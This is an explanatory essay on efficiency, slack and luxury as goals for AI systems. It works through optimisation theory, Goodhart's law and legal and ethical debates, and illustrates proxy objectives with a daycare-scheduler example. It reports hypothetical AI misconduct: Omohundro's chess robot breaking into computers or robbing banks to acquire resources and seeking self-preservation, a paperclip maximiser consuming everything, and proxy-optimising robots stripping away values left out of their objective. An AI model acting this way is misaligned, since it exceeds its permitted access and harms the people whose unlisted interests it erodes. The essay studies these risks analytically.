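# Efficiency as a goal for AI, and what it does to slack and luxury

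## What efficiency, slack and luxury mean

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial systems do what the people who build and use them want. One of its smaller disputes is about efficiency. Engineers mostly treat it as a virtue for a system to avoid wasting electricity, money or other people's time. Some writers on alignment have argued that the drive to waste nothing is itself a hazard, because a system that removes whatever its objective counts as waste will also remove spare time, spare capacity and small pleasures that people would rather have kept. The usual reply is that such a system is merely efficient at the wrong thing. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the key terms a little differently.

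### Efficiency

Efficiency is the amount of a specified output that a process yields per unit of a specified input. The word has no definite meaning until someone names both. An engine that turns 40 per cent of the energy in its fuel into motion is more efficient than one that turns 30 per cent, if fuel is the input and motion the output. A racing team may care more about power per kilogram of engine, and the engine that wastes more fuel can easily be the more efficient one by that ratio. Improving one ratio can even worsen the other. Physics limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work, and an ideal engine reaches that limit only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power.

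Speed and cheapness are special cases of efficiency. A fast process uses time efficiently, a cheap one uses money efficiently, and a process can be either without being the other. An engine's job usually makes it obvious which ratio to use. The choice is much less obvious for a school, a hospital, a family or an economy. An economy, for example, might be good at raising measured output per hour worked but poor at raising happiness per hour worked. People who disagree about what any of these is for will also disagree about how efficient it is, and measurement won't settle their disagreement.

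### Slack

Zvi Mowshowitz, an essayist who writes on AI and rationality, gave "slack" its present sense in a 2017 essay of that name on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on alignment appeared. He defined it as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". The *Slack* entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment researchers, uses the same definition and notes that writers often capitalise the term to distinguish it from the everyday word. Project managers already used the word in a narrower sense, in which a task has slack if it can slip by a few days without delaying the tasks that depend on it or the project's completion.

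Mowshowitz describes two kinds of benefit from slack without separating them. Slack gives people a margin for error and lets them turn down a bad trade, wait for a better one and plan for the long term, all of which makes them more effective at whatever they are doing. He also lists playing games, having fun, standing by one's friends and being honest without worrying how it looks, which people want whether or not they help with anything else. A defence of slack based on the first kind of benefit may not justify the second.

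The formula is puzzling because "binding constraint" sounds redundant if a constraint is something that binds. A later essay, "Another Look at 'Slack'", addresses this and other puzzles, condensing a 14,000-word article for a philosophy journal. (Mowshowitz is listed among the article's authors as credit for the core idea, which need not mean that he endorses every refinement.) The essay starts from the old quip that the law in its majestic equality forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The rich are under that constraint as much as anyone, but it doesn't bind them because they were going to sleep at home anyway. So a constraint rules out options, and it binds only when those options mattered to what someone would do. The essay also allows for probability. Losing a spare key changes nothing on the day, but it makes a lockout certain if the other key goes missing too, and in that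 sense the loss already matters.

So slack can grow in more than one way. Suppose a tenant's rent is due on the first of the month. The landlord might drop the deadline, which removes the constraint. The tenant might save three months' rent, which keeps the deadline but adds a buffer. Or the tenant might find a job that offers extra shifts, which adds an option for raising the money when it's needed. Buffers and options overlap, since savings give the tenant more options and extra shifts can add to savings. In all three cases, the rent no longer determines what the tenant does.

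Slack also differs from freedom as political philosophers tend to discuss it. They focus mostly on constraints that other people impose. Slack depends on those constraints, but also on the weather, the length of the day and promises that a person was glad to make. A parent who has agreed to attend a school recital is no less free in the political sense, but has less slack that evening.

Slack is an absence, but it comes in degrees. The essay compares it to a hole, whose size depends on how the material around it is arranged. Counting constraints doesn't measure slack, because a single tight one can be a bottleneck, while a dozen loose ones leave plenty of room. For the same reason, more resources don't always help. Extra money does little for someone who is short of sleep and can't buy any. Removing a constraint can even reduce people's slack if it starts a contest in which they must spend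 what they have to keep up.

This seems right, but it makes slack hard to capture in a single figure. A hospital can have very different amounts of slack in its beds, its nurses and its cash. To measure slack, we have to specify the constraint, much as we have to specify the input and output to measure efficiency.

### Slack in optimisation

Mathematicians have a version of the idea in which the figure is exact, because they do name the constraint. In a standard optimisation problem someone chooses a plan *x* to make an objective *f(x)* as large as possible while keeping some quantity *g(x)* at or below a limit *b*. The slack in that limit is the unused part:

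*s = b − g(x)*

A van that can carry 1,000 kilograms but is carrying 800 has 200 kilograms of slack. Its utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is 0.8. When slack is zero, the capacity limit binds.

Each limit also has a price, usually written λ, which is the rate at which the best achievable *f* would improve if the limit were a little looser. Under standard conditions the best plan satisfies

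*λ × s = 0*

a rule known as complementary slackness. At least one of the two must be zero, so if the best plan leaves any of a limit unused, the price of that limit is zero. If profit on the day's deliveries is the objective and the most profitable plan loads 800 kilograms, then a slightly bigger van would add nothing to profit. A slightly smaller one would cost nothing either.

A dispatcher might still be glad of the spare 200 kilograms when a customer rings at noon with another order. This is consistent with the rule, which means only that the spare room has no marginal value *to the objective as written*. If late orders matter, someone has to include the chance of one in *f* or add a limit that keeps room free. Otherwise, a planner looking only at *f* would swap the van for a smaller one as soon as that saved a penny.

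### Luxuries, goals and targets

A luxury is something wanted beyond what a given purpose requires, so judged by that purpose alone, it uses resources unnecessarily. An orchestra on a ship is a luxury if the ship's purpose is to get people across an ocean alive, but it is part of the output if the purpose is a good holiday. Slack and luxury overlap but are not the same. A free evening is slack, and a concert is a luxury that someone might spend it on. For people who want the free evening for itself, it is both slack and a luxury.

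That last case depends on an older distinction from philosophy. A terminal goal is pursued for its own sake, as most parents want their children to be happy. An instrumental goal serves some other goal, as when the same parents want a pay rise to cover the school trip. The boundary between the two can move. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, gives the example of being known as a man of one's word, which people once prized as highly as anything in life. In his account, contract law and modern policing took over much of reputation's role, and what had looked like a terminal goal became a mildly attractive trait. Slack is likely to be similarly hard to classify.

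Designers have to give a machine a goal it can compute, so they usually give it a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for education. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. When teachers drill past papers, marks rise but become a poor guide to what pupils know. In a stronger version of the law, what the measure stood for also gets worse. Drilling crowds out teaching, and pupils get better marks than their predecessors but know less.

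How strongly a system optimises its target also matters. A maximiser always takes the option that scores highest, like a route planner that sends a driver down a farm track to save four seconds. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold, such as any route under half an hour. Both can use the same proxy, but saving four seconds makes no difference to a satisficer when both routes take less than half an hour.

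### Where the dispute came from

Armstrong made the case against efficiency in a 2014 LessWrong essay, "Steelmanning inefficiency". To steelman a position is to build the strongest version of an argument one rejects, and Armstrong chose inefficiency as a hard case because his readers admired efficiency. He opened by claiming that efficiency is the most dangerous thing in the universe. A superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips, he argued, would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. Asking for a fixed number would not help much, since the machine could always raise its confidence slightly by building more equipment to count them and more defences to guard them. Armstrong blamed the habit of always choosing the maximal outcome. He argued that the goal would be fairly harmless if the machine could stop once it had almost certainly done the job.

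From there the essay moves through imperfect measurement, bad management, the loss of traditions nobody had written down, and the fragility of systems with nothing in reserve. In the discussion that followed, Armstrong said that many of the individual points were valid but that he could "shred" the central thesis. He had collected arguments already in circulation, stretched them past the range where they hold, and added some rhetorical tricks. One of these tricks, which bears on everything above, was to leave efficiency undefined on purpose. In the paperclip passage the word means maximising. Later it means chasing a formal metric, and elsewhere something close to economic growth, so evidence against one appears to count against all of them. His main lesson from the exercise was that the value of efficiency depends critically on which improvements people count as efficiency.

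So the essay is a useful collection of arguments, but it isn't evidence that Armstrong thinks efficiency is bad. Each argument has to be judged separately.

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes on AI risk, was inclined to like efficiency and wanted to know why other people don't. In "Unpopularity of efficiency", she wrote that the efficiency of a process is the rate at which it turns what you have into what you want, which is nearly a definition of goodness. Yet parents don't wish for their children to grow up efficiently, and a couple who planned an efficient Valentine's Day would seem to be dreading it. Her first instinct was that critics should complain about the goal rather than about efficiency. Others have developed this instinct into the claim that true efficiency already includes everything anyone values. But she conceded that people often don't know exactly what they value and are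 even worse at putting it into numbers, so deliberately pursuing efficiency does seem to leave things out. She wasn't sure whether this makes the results worse than not trying, but she guessed that it usually doesn't and that people remember the times when it does.

One reader suggested a plainer explanation, which is that people mostly hear the word "efficiency" when an authority is forcing it on them. Someone who finds a quicker way to do their own chores says they have found a better way. The same reader listed what tends to go wrong in the name of efficiency: Goodhart's law, optimising for somebody else's values, optimising too early, and the removal of slack. These complaints need different remedies. A better metric might deal with Goodhart's law and still leave staff with no spare time.

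### The daycare centre

Grace's example was a childcare centre that cares "only for efficiency". She suggested that people probably mean the centre keeps its costs as low as it legally can, perhaps by putting many children in a room with little supervision. Her example doesn't involve AI, though she compared designing a centre to aligning an AI. Suppose the owner hands the staff rota to a scheduling system and tells it to minimise cost per child within the law.

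The figures in this example are invented. The centre looks after 24 children for ten hours a day, and the law requires one carer for every four children, or 60 carer-hours. The owner's list of necessary tasks (meals, nappies, naps and handovers to parents) takes 45. The centre employs seven carers and pays for 70 carer-hours. The scheduler counts the 25 hours beyond the list as waste. Carers spend them reading a second story, waiting while a two-year-old puts on her own shoes, or talking to a worried father at the door.

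The scheduler first cuts the staff to six carers. The legal ratio allows no fewer, and 15 unhurried hours remain only because the law requires more staff than the task list does. Measured against the task list, those hours are slack with a price of zero, so filling them adds no cost. The scheduler therefore adds 15 hours of record-keeping and tidying that the owner had been paying someone else to do, all of which a carer can do without leaving the room. Utilisation of the carers' time has gone from about 0.64 to 1. Cost per child has fallen twice, the centre is within the law, and every task on the list still gets done.

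The unhurried time was what alignment researchers call an omitted attribute, something people value that the proxy objective leaves out. Nobody set the scheduler to remove it. Is the centre now more efficient, or only more efficient at something the parents never asked for? If the owner's mistake was to leave the spare hours out of the objective, could she have included them, and in what units? The carers may have needed those hours to cope when two of them are ill, in which case the centre will do its own job worse without them. Or the children and their parents may simply have wanted the second story. If the owner restores the 25 hours while the centre across the road, with the same software, does not, how long can she keep paying for them?

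## Whether efficiency can be a goal in itself

The daycare owner told her scheduler to minimise cost per child, but she probably didn't care about that ratio itself and wanted the money for something else. In one sense, efficiency can obviously be a goal in itself, because a designer can give a machine any objective that the machine can compute, and output per unit of input is easy to compute. People sometimes seem to have such goals too, like the driver who coasts down hills for the pleasure of watching the fuel gauge stay still. It is harder to say whether anybody has a reason to want efficiency beyond their reasons to want what it produces and to keep what it saves.

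A process's efficiency depends only on its inputs and outputs. If two processes use and produce the same things, they are equally efficient, so valuing efficiency gives no reason to prefer either. Efficiency makes a difference as a separate goal only when it conflicts with a person's other goals, and they accept less of what they want in return for a better ratio of output to input.

### Ratios and totals

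Suppose option A costs £1 and yields £10, while option B costs £100 and yields £500. A returns £10 per pound and B returns £5, so a system that maximises the ratio of yield to cost takes A. After costs, though, A leaves £9 and B leaves £400, so the system gives up £391 to get the better ratio.

The problem gets worse when returns diminish, as they do in most activities. Suppose that spending *x* pounds on something yields 20√*x* pounds. The largest net gain is £100, which comes from spending £100 to get £200. Spending £1 yields £20, which is a much better ratio but a net gain of only £19. Spending a penny yields £2, or 200 times the outlay. The ratio maximiser can always improve its score by spending less, until it reaches zero, where the ratio is undefined.

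A project's ratio of benefits to costs also depends on whether a harm is subtracted from the benefits or added to the costs, but its net gain does not. Suppose B, which costs £100 and produces £500 in benefits, also causes £50 worth of noise. Its net gain is £350 under either method, but its ratio is 4.5 (450/100) if the noise is subtracted from the benefits and about 3.3 (500/150) if it is added to the costs. A rival project with a ratio of 4 would therefore rank below B under the first method and above it under the second.

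Ranking by ratio is still the right method in some cases. Suppose someone has £100 to spend, has no use for any money left over, and can repeat A as often as they like. A hundred rounds of A yield £1,000, while one round of B yields £500. The total yield is the budget multiplied by the ratio, so the best ratio gives the best total. If A is available only once but people can buy any fraction of B, starting with the highest ratio and working down still gives the best total, because A plus 99% of B yields £505. But if B is all or nothing, buying A first leaves £99, which is too little for B, and the total is £10 instead of £500.

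Ratios are a good guide when the budget is fixed and the options are divisible or repeatable. A charity choosing where to send its next thousand pounds may be close to that situation. Even then, the ratio is a quick way to find the largest total, and people should drop it when it no longer does that.

The output also has to be worth having. An efficient poisoner is worse than a wasteful one, because he kills more people with the same amount of poison. One could coherently hold that efficiency is good in itself only when it serves something good, much as some philosophers think happiness is good only when people deserve it. But anyone who holds this view must sometimes choose a more efficient process that makes less medicine over a less efficient one that makes more, and it's hard to see how they could justify this to the patients who go without.

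In "Equity versus Efficiency" (1990), the economist Julian Le Grand argued that efficiency is a secondary aim that has meaning only in relation to primary aims, which can include fairness. Economists often describe governments as trading efficiency off against fairness, but a government that accepts slower growth for a fairer distribution is trading growth for fairness, and it can do so efficiently or inefficiently. Similarly, a daycare owner who says she has to balance efficiency against kindness is balancing low costs against kindness.

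### Wealth as the output

Legal scholars had a parallel dispute around 1980. Richard Posner, a law professor at Chicago who later became a federal judge, had proposed that judges should decide cases to maximise society's wealth. He defined wealth as the money value of everything people have, priced at what they would pay for it or, if they already own it, what they would demand to give it up. Writers on law and economics call a rule efficient if it raises wealth in this sense. Society's resources are roughly fixed at any moment, so raising total wealth also raises the return on those resources, and Posner's principle avoids the mistake of choosing A over B. His critics doubted that wealth was worth anything in itself.

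Ronald Dworkin and Anthony Kronman discussed Posner's principle of wealth maximization in a *Journal of Legal Studies* symposium, *Change in the Common Law* (1980), and Posner answered both. In *Is Wealth a Value?*, Dworkin (1980) imagined that Derek has a book he would sell for $2 and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, which costs less than the two would have spent on haggling. Derek gets nothing, but society's wealth has risen because the book now belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin thought this society was not better in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh. In a harsher version, Derek is poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only to buy medicine. Society's wealth still rises when the book goes to Amartya, who is rich and will probably never read it.

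Posner replied that the principle explained many common law rules and was also an attractive ethical guide, at least for the kinds of cases common law judges decide. He also argued that people in a market mostly get rich by supplying things that others will pay for, so a society that pursues wealth will tend to reward work and honest dealing. Dworkin answered such arguments by saying that a defender has to name the further good and show that aiming at wealth reliably produces it. Posner later moved some way towards this position. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), he wrote that the strongest argument for maximising wealth was pragmatic, not moral.

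Dworkin's example seems to me close to decisive, because it is hard to find anything good about the forced transfer that doesn't come from some fact about Derek or Amartya. It is a weaker objection to using wealth as a rule of thumb. Judges know little about how much litigants enjoy their books, and a rule that usually tracks people's interests may do better than judges' guesses about happiness.

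*The Evaluative Emptiness of the Economic Approach to Law*, a later essay on the law and economics blog TOTM, describes a persistent misunderstanding that economic analysis tries to prove existing institutions good, and says this confusion is clearest in the debates over Posner's rule. The essay also cites the economist George Stigler's suggestion that any lasting institution must be efficient, or it would have disappeared. Even if Stigler was right, the qualities that help an institution survive may do little for the people who live under it.

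### Who pays for waste

Resources have other uses, so wasting them usually leaves somebody worse off. If a daycare centre heats an empty room all winter, the money can't go towards wages or lower fees. The people who would have benefited may never find out, which makes their loss easy to overlook.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its most extreme form. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with suns heating empty rooms and energy disappearing down black holes. An advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support people with good lives, so every year of delay in settling the universe means fewer such lives. Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to hold about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With technology that researchers have at least outlined, each star might power 10<sup>42</sup> computing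 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If computers can simulate minds, the supercluster could therefore support around 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century, and each second of delay loses about 10<sup>29</sup> of them. Even with only biological humans, at ten billion per star, Bostrom estimates that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost per second.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the lives are worth living, that each counts for as much however many others there are, and that a good life matters as much in the distant future as it does now. Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be relaxed a little without changing the result. The argument also allows a broad view of what makes life good, which could include relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, so people who care about luxuries needn't reject it for that reason.

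Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who cares about total wellbeing should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people's actions now are unlikely to delay settlement by more than decades. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity or permanently limited its potential would lose nearly all of the value. He calculates that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On his computing estimate, that delay forgoes about 10<sup>43</sup> lives. Even someone who counts every unused star as a loss should therefore accept an enormous amount of idle time if it makes such a catastrophe slightly less likely.

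In the case against waste, waste is bad only because of the lives that nobody gets to live, so if idleness makes those lives more likely, the argument favours idleness. Later uses of the phrase "astronomical waste" tend to be consistent with this. According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, later writers usually mean the loss from never expanding, or expanding badly, rather than the loss from delay.

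Ethicists disagree about whether this kind of waste has victims. On a person-affecting view, the people who matter are mainly those who exist now or will come to exist, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom says that someone with this view has much less reason to mind the empty suns. They might still favour speed if faster progress might let people now alive survive to enjoy the results, but they would have to weigh that against the danger. This dispute doesn't affect the case of the heated room in the daycare centre, because the carers and parents already exist.

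### A ratio as a threshold

Many people think that classical utilitarianism is too demanding. It requires a person always to do whatever has the best outcome, which can leave her with no spare money or free evenings. On this view, it might seem that nobody is ever entitled to waste that leaves people worse off. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, the philosopher Konstantin Weber (2025) suggests that morality instead requires a sufficient amount of extra good for each extra unit of burden.

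To compare an action *a* with a less burdensome action *b* that has a worse outcome, he defines a burden-utility ratio:

*BUR(a, b) = (goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)*

Burden here can mean either lost welfare or the effort of will an action takes. An action is permissible if no better alternative is equally or less burdensome, and if no more burdensome alternative does enough extra good, relative to its extra burden, to reach a set threshold.

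Options A and B show how Weber's rule differs from maximising a ratio. Here the yield counts as goodness, the spending counts as burden, and doing nothing is a third option. Moving from nothing to A gains 10 for a burden of 1. Moving from A to B gains another 490 for a further burden of 99, a ratio of about 4.95. If the threshold is 4, B is obligatory. If it is 6, doing nothing is wrong, but the agent may choose either A or B. If it is 12, all three are permissible. A ratio maximiser would always choose A, but Weber's rule never requires choosing A over B.

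Weber arrived at a ratio after rejecting views that set a minimum for good done or a limit on burdens borne. Two of his cases show why he wanted to include both quantities. In Flowers, a billing error has left someone with a spare bouquet. An elderly neighbour would enjoy it a little, but delivering it would mean leaving a comfortable chair and going out in bad weather. The burden is tiny, yet Weber thinks nobody deserves moral blame for staying in, because the benefit is small too. In Train, someone stuck on the tracks can save himself only by blowing up a train full of passengers. He will die if he refuses, but Weber thinks he must refuse because so many lives are at stake.

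Under the rule, gross waste is wrong. Suppose a rescuer goes into a burning building, at a risk nobody could have required her to take, and brings out two people when she could have brought out three, because she slightly dislikes the third. Bringing him out too would have saved a life at trivial extra burden to her, so leaving him is wrong. The rule also allows some preferences. Someone giving away her savings may choose a medical charity because her late mother worked on the disease it addresses, even if another charity does slightly more good. The difference in good may be too small to require her to give up that attachment.

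This seems a better account of what people object to in waste than any principle of maximum efficiency, but it protects slack less than it first appears to. Suppose €50 saves one life and a person ought to give it. If each further €50 saves another life and the threshold stays constant, she may have to keep giving until she has very little left. Weber accepts that obligations can become this heavy. He points out that each €50 hurts more than the last, so the ratio falls as she gets poorer, and he sees no need for the further allowance that the philosopher Ulla Wessels proposed for people who already carry heavy burdens. Still, if enough good uses for the money remain, she may lose most of her slack before the ratio drops below the threshold.

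Weber doesn't say what the threshold should be, and applying his rule requires measuring goodness and burden numerically. His proposal is about when people deserve blame, and he notes that someone could accept it and still think we always have most reason to do what has the best outcome. The owner who keeps her carers unhurried might be blameless on his view even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

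### How economising arises without anyone specifying it

A system might economise even if nobody made efficiency one of its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) listed efficiency as the first of four drives he expected in self-improving systems, along with self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes drives as tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced systems unless something explicitly counteracts them.

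Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the argument with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has to find a better search algorithm only once to benefit in every later game, so it gains more by finding one early. Using memory, electricity and time more efficiently would also raise its expected number of wins, so it has a reason to economise on all of them, but only as a means of winning. Because most goals take resources, Omohundro expects the same tendency in systems with very different goals.

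He also describes how such a system would divide resources among its parts. Under his resource balance principle, an extra unit of a resource should add the same amount to expected utility wherever the system puts it. (Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.) If one part would gain more from an extra unit than another would lose by giving it up, the system can improve by moving the unit across. For a fixed quantity *R* of some resource, split into amounts *r₁*, *r₂* and so on, the condition for every part that receives any is

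*∂U/∂rᵢ = λ*

where *U* is expected utility and λ is the price of the limit on *R*, in the same sense as the price of a constraint in an ordinary optimisation problem.

Suppose the robot has six units of computing to divide between studying openings and searching endgames. These invented figures give the extra wins per hundred games from each successive unit:

| Unit | Openings | Endgames |
|---|---|---|
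| 1st | 8 | 6 |
| 2nd | 5 | 4 |
| 3rd | 3 | 3 |
| 4th | 1 | 2 |

If it starts with four units on openings and two on endgames, it gets 27 extra wins. The fourth unit on openings adds only one win, while a third on endgames would add three, so moving that unit to endgames raises the total to 29. The last unit on each part now adds three wins, and no further move helps. Openings are still more productive on average, with 16 wins against 13 from the same amount of computing, but the average doesn't matter to the decision.

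A part that never contributes as much as λ gets no resources. If the robot came with a store of jokes to amuse spectators, the principle would give that memory to chess, because jokes win no games. The robot would still keep some things that look spare, such as backups. Omohundro expects systems to keep redundant copies of their data in separate places, because losing the data would mean fewer wins.

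Efficiency of this kind is almost the reverse of efficiency as a terminal goal. A system that cared only about wins per unit of computing might stop after one very cheap win. Omohundro's robot has a reason to acquire as much computing as it can, and he suggests that it might break into other computers or rob banks to pay for more. So the danger in Armstrong's paperclip example comes mostly from an objective with no point at which more output stops counting. Economising makes such a system more capable, but the system doesn't pursue the ratio. (A true ratio maximiser might not be safe either. If its objective left out the cost of research, it could spend without limit on improving its score.)

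The argument is a deduction about an idealised agent, supported by a thought experiment, so it applies to a real system only as far as that system resembles the ideal. The robot has to plan ahead, understand its own workings well enough to improve them, and expect to run long enough for the gains to outweigh the resources spent on the improvement. A program that plays one game and then shuts down has little to gain from redesigning its search. The argument does show that a system can pursue efficiency even when its objective doesn't include it. Omohundro's remedy is to put prosocial terms in the objective, which might give the robot reason to keep the jokes for its spectators, and to build laws and enforcement around the system.

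### The defence that cannot fail

Readers of Armstrong's essay defended efficiency with the same remedy. One defined efficiency as the number of your true goals that you achieve for the resources you spend. If stability, spare capacity or tradition helps with those goals, an efficient plan will include it. A school that drills its pupils into perfect marks but leaves them knowing less is grossly inefficient, because its goal was to educate them. Another reader said that most complaints about efficiency are about achieving the wrong thing efficiently, or about imitating efficiency without getting its benefits. This reader compared rejecting the defence to complaining that the patent office always has an answer to perpetual motion machines.

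Armstrong had anticipated this in the essay and called it a fully general counterargument, which on LessWrong means one that works equally well against any claim. Whenever a drive for efficiency disappoints, its defenders can say that it wasn't efficient enough. He said they then add more measurements and boxes to tick, without questioning whether measuring was the right approach. The first reader replied that measuring takes time and money, so a school that spent its whole budget on data would be wasting it. The reader thought it better to allow for uncertainty about one's goals, for instance by trying several teaching methods and judging them by several imperfect tests. Armstrong then playfully asked whether the reader had noticed that his own attack on fully general counterarguments was itself one. The reader hadn't, and thought it was closer to a straw man, because it assumed that efficiency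 is only about collecting data.

The defenders of efficiency are right about the concept. If efficiency means getting as much as possible of everything people want from what they have, nobody has a reason to want less of it. Critics who point to a lost tradition or an exhausted workforce are describing losses that a complete account of efficiency would include.

Armstrong's complaint still has force, because a claim that is true by definition can't support any particular reform. The comparison with the patent office fails here because a working perpetual motion machine would prove the physics wrong, while no failed reorganisation could prove that achieving one's true goals is a bad idea. When a manager says that efficiency is good and therefore the rota must change, efficiency is good by the reader's definition, but the reason for changing the rota is usually cost per child. The argument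 works only if someone shows that, in this case, reducing the cost per child also helps to achieve those true goals.

The broad definition has a further drawback for an owner who doesn't fully know her goals, because she can no longer calculate how efficient she is. Suppose the 25 unhurried hours cost £400 a day, and she suspects that they matter to the children but isn't sure. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that they are worth £2,000 a day, and otherwise nothing, their expected value is £500 and she should keep them. If she puts the chance at one in six, the expected value is about £333 and she should cut them. Counting slack among her goals improves on the scheduler's task list by allowing her to consider it, but her decision now depends on a probability that she more or less made up.

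Her calculation also covers only the possibilities she has thought of. She may find out only after the conversations at the door stop that a worried father relied on them. She could hold back a few hours for reasons she can't yet name, and a defender could call that efficient too, but the definition doesn't help her decide how many hours. Similarly, people revise their measures of value as they learn, and Armstrong noted that they have no higher measure for doing this efficiently.

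Whether something is efficient also depends on whose goals count. One reader observed that a group of people with different aims has to worry about politics and compromise as well as efficiency. The owner wants to stay in business, the carers want a bearable day, and the parents want low fees and the second story. "Everything we want" isn't a single output until they agree on how to weigh these aims. If the owner tells them that the new rota is more efficient, they can reasonably ask which aims she counted and how she weighted them, and then check whether she is right.

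## How an objective that leaves slack out removes it

A system has no reason to remove something merely because its objective leaves it out, but it does have a reason if that thing uses resources that could serve the objective. The daycare scheduler's objective didn't include unhurried time. The carers' spare hours cost wages, though, and the scheduler's task was to save wages, so it had a reason to cut those hours.

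### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this observation into a mathematical model. It describes the world with *L* numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about, such as low fees or unhurried time. The person's utility, *U*, rises when any of these numbers rises. The attributes share a limited resource, and the model represents this limit with a function, *C*, that rises with every attribute and can't exceed zero. Once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another. No attribute can fall below a minimum, *b*.

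The person can change the world only by instructing a robot. Listing every attribute would be impractical, so the person gives the robot a proxy objective based on *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then gradually changes the world, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes almost nothing else about how the robot works.

Theorem 1 covers any proxy that rises continuously with each attribute it includes. If the robot's changes settle at some final state, every omitted attribute in that state is at its floor:

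*sₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k*

To prove this, suppose unhurried time is an omitted attribute and the final state still contains a little of it. The robot could remove some, which would free part of the shared resource, and use that to increase an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be within the limit and would score higher, so the earlier state can't have been final. Omohundro's chess robot gives up its jokes for the same reason. The robot will remove all the slack it can, however much people value it and however little the proxy gains.

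Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be a bad one. If the omitted attributes matter little, gains in the others may make up for losing them. Whether the person ends up worse off depends on how much of the omitted attributes is lost for each gain in the rest.

### The daycare centre in two numbers

Let *x* stand for the output that the daycare scheduler counts and *s* for unhurried time, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The centre's resources allow any combination with *x² + s² ≤ 100*. Parents and carers value the two equally, so a combination is worth *x + s*. The centre starts at (4, 9), worth 13, and the scheduler raises *x* as far as it can. These invented figures show one route it might take:

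| Output *x* | Slack *s* | Total value | Slack lost per further unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 7.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | – |

The centre starts with some of its resources unused, since 4² + 9² is 97, below the limit of 100, so it can raise output slightly without losing slack. Further gains in output reduce slack, but at first by less than output rises, so the total still grows. The total is highest when output and slack are both 7.07. Beyond that point, each gain in output is smaller than the loss of slack, and the last tenth of a unit of output uses up 1.41 units of slack.

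The owner can't see any of this in the scheduler's own score, because *x* rises the whole way. If she also asked the parents, she might not learn much sooner. The total falls below its starting value only when *x* passes about 9.28, and by then the scheduler has made 88 per cent of the improvement it will ever make. If she stopped a trial at *x* = 7, she would find that output was up and people were happier overall, and she would probably let the scheduler carry on.

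### When the loss has no bottom

Slack in this example can't fall below zero, so the centre never ends up with less than 10, which is at most 3 below where it started. That loss may be painful, but Theorem 2 is about omitted attributes that can fall much further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit must reduce the person's utility to *u* or lower. They prove that this can happen for any *u*, given two conditions. The first is that for every *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, which may have to be lower for a lower *u*.

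Among all possible states worth at least some level *u*, one has the highest proxy score, because the set is compact. If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the robot can beat that score by taking a little more from the attribute and using it to raise the proxy. The resulting state scores higher than every state worth *u* or more, so it must be worth less than *u*. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore ends up below *u*, whatever route it takes and whichever attributes the proxy includes.

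A different resource limit makes the size of the loss easier to see. Suppose the centre must keep *2ˣ + 2ˢ* at or below 32, and that it starts at its best point, (4, 4), which is worth 8. Output can never exceed 5, because 2⁵ is already 32, but the scheduler can always get slightly closer to 5 by giving up more slack. If slack has a floor of zero, the centre ends at about (4.95, 0), worth 4.95. With a floor of −10, the total is about −5, and with a floor of −100, it is about −95. From there, lowering the floor by one more unit reduces the total by almost exactly one and adds almost no output.

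The compactness condition excludes cases where slack can be exchanged for output indefinitely without lowering their total. If the limit were *x + s ≤ 13*, the scheduler could keep swapping slack for output one for one, and the total would stay at 13 however low the floor. So the theorem requires an exchange that gets worse as it continues, which diminishing returns can provide. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it is enough for the benefit from each attribute, per unit of resource it uses, to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows.

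So it matters greatly which attributes an objective omits. A centre can't have fewer than zero spare hours, but debts can keep growing, and people's health or trust can deteriorate a long way. The limit on lost hours also doesn't necessarily limit the harm, because losing the last spare hour could be a disaster even if losing the first was a mild nuisance. In that case, *x + s* is the wrong formula for what people value.

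The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The system starts with a random or chronological ranking, which gives high diversity and wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also eventually leaves the designer worse off.

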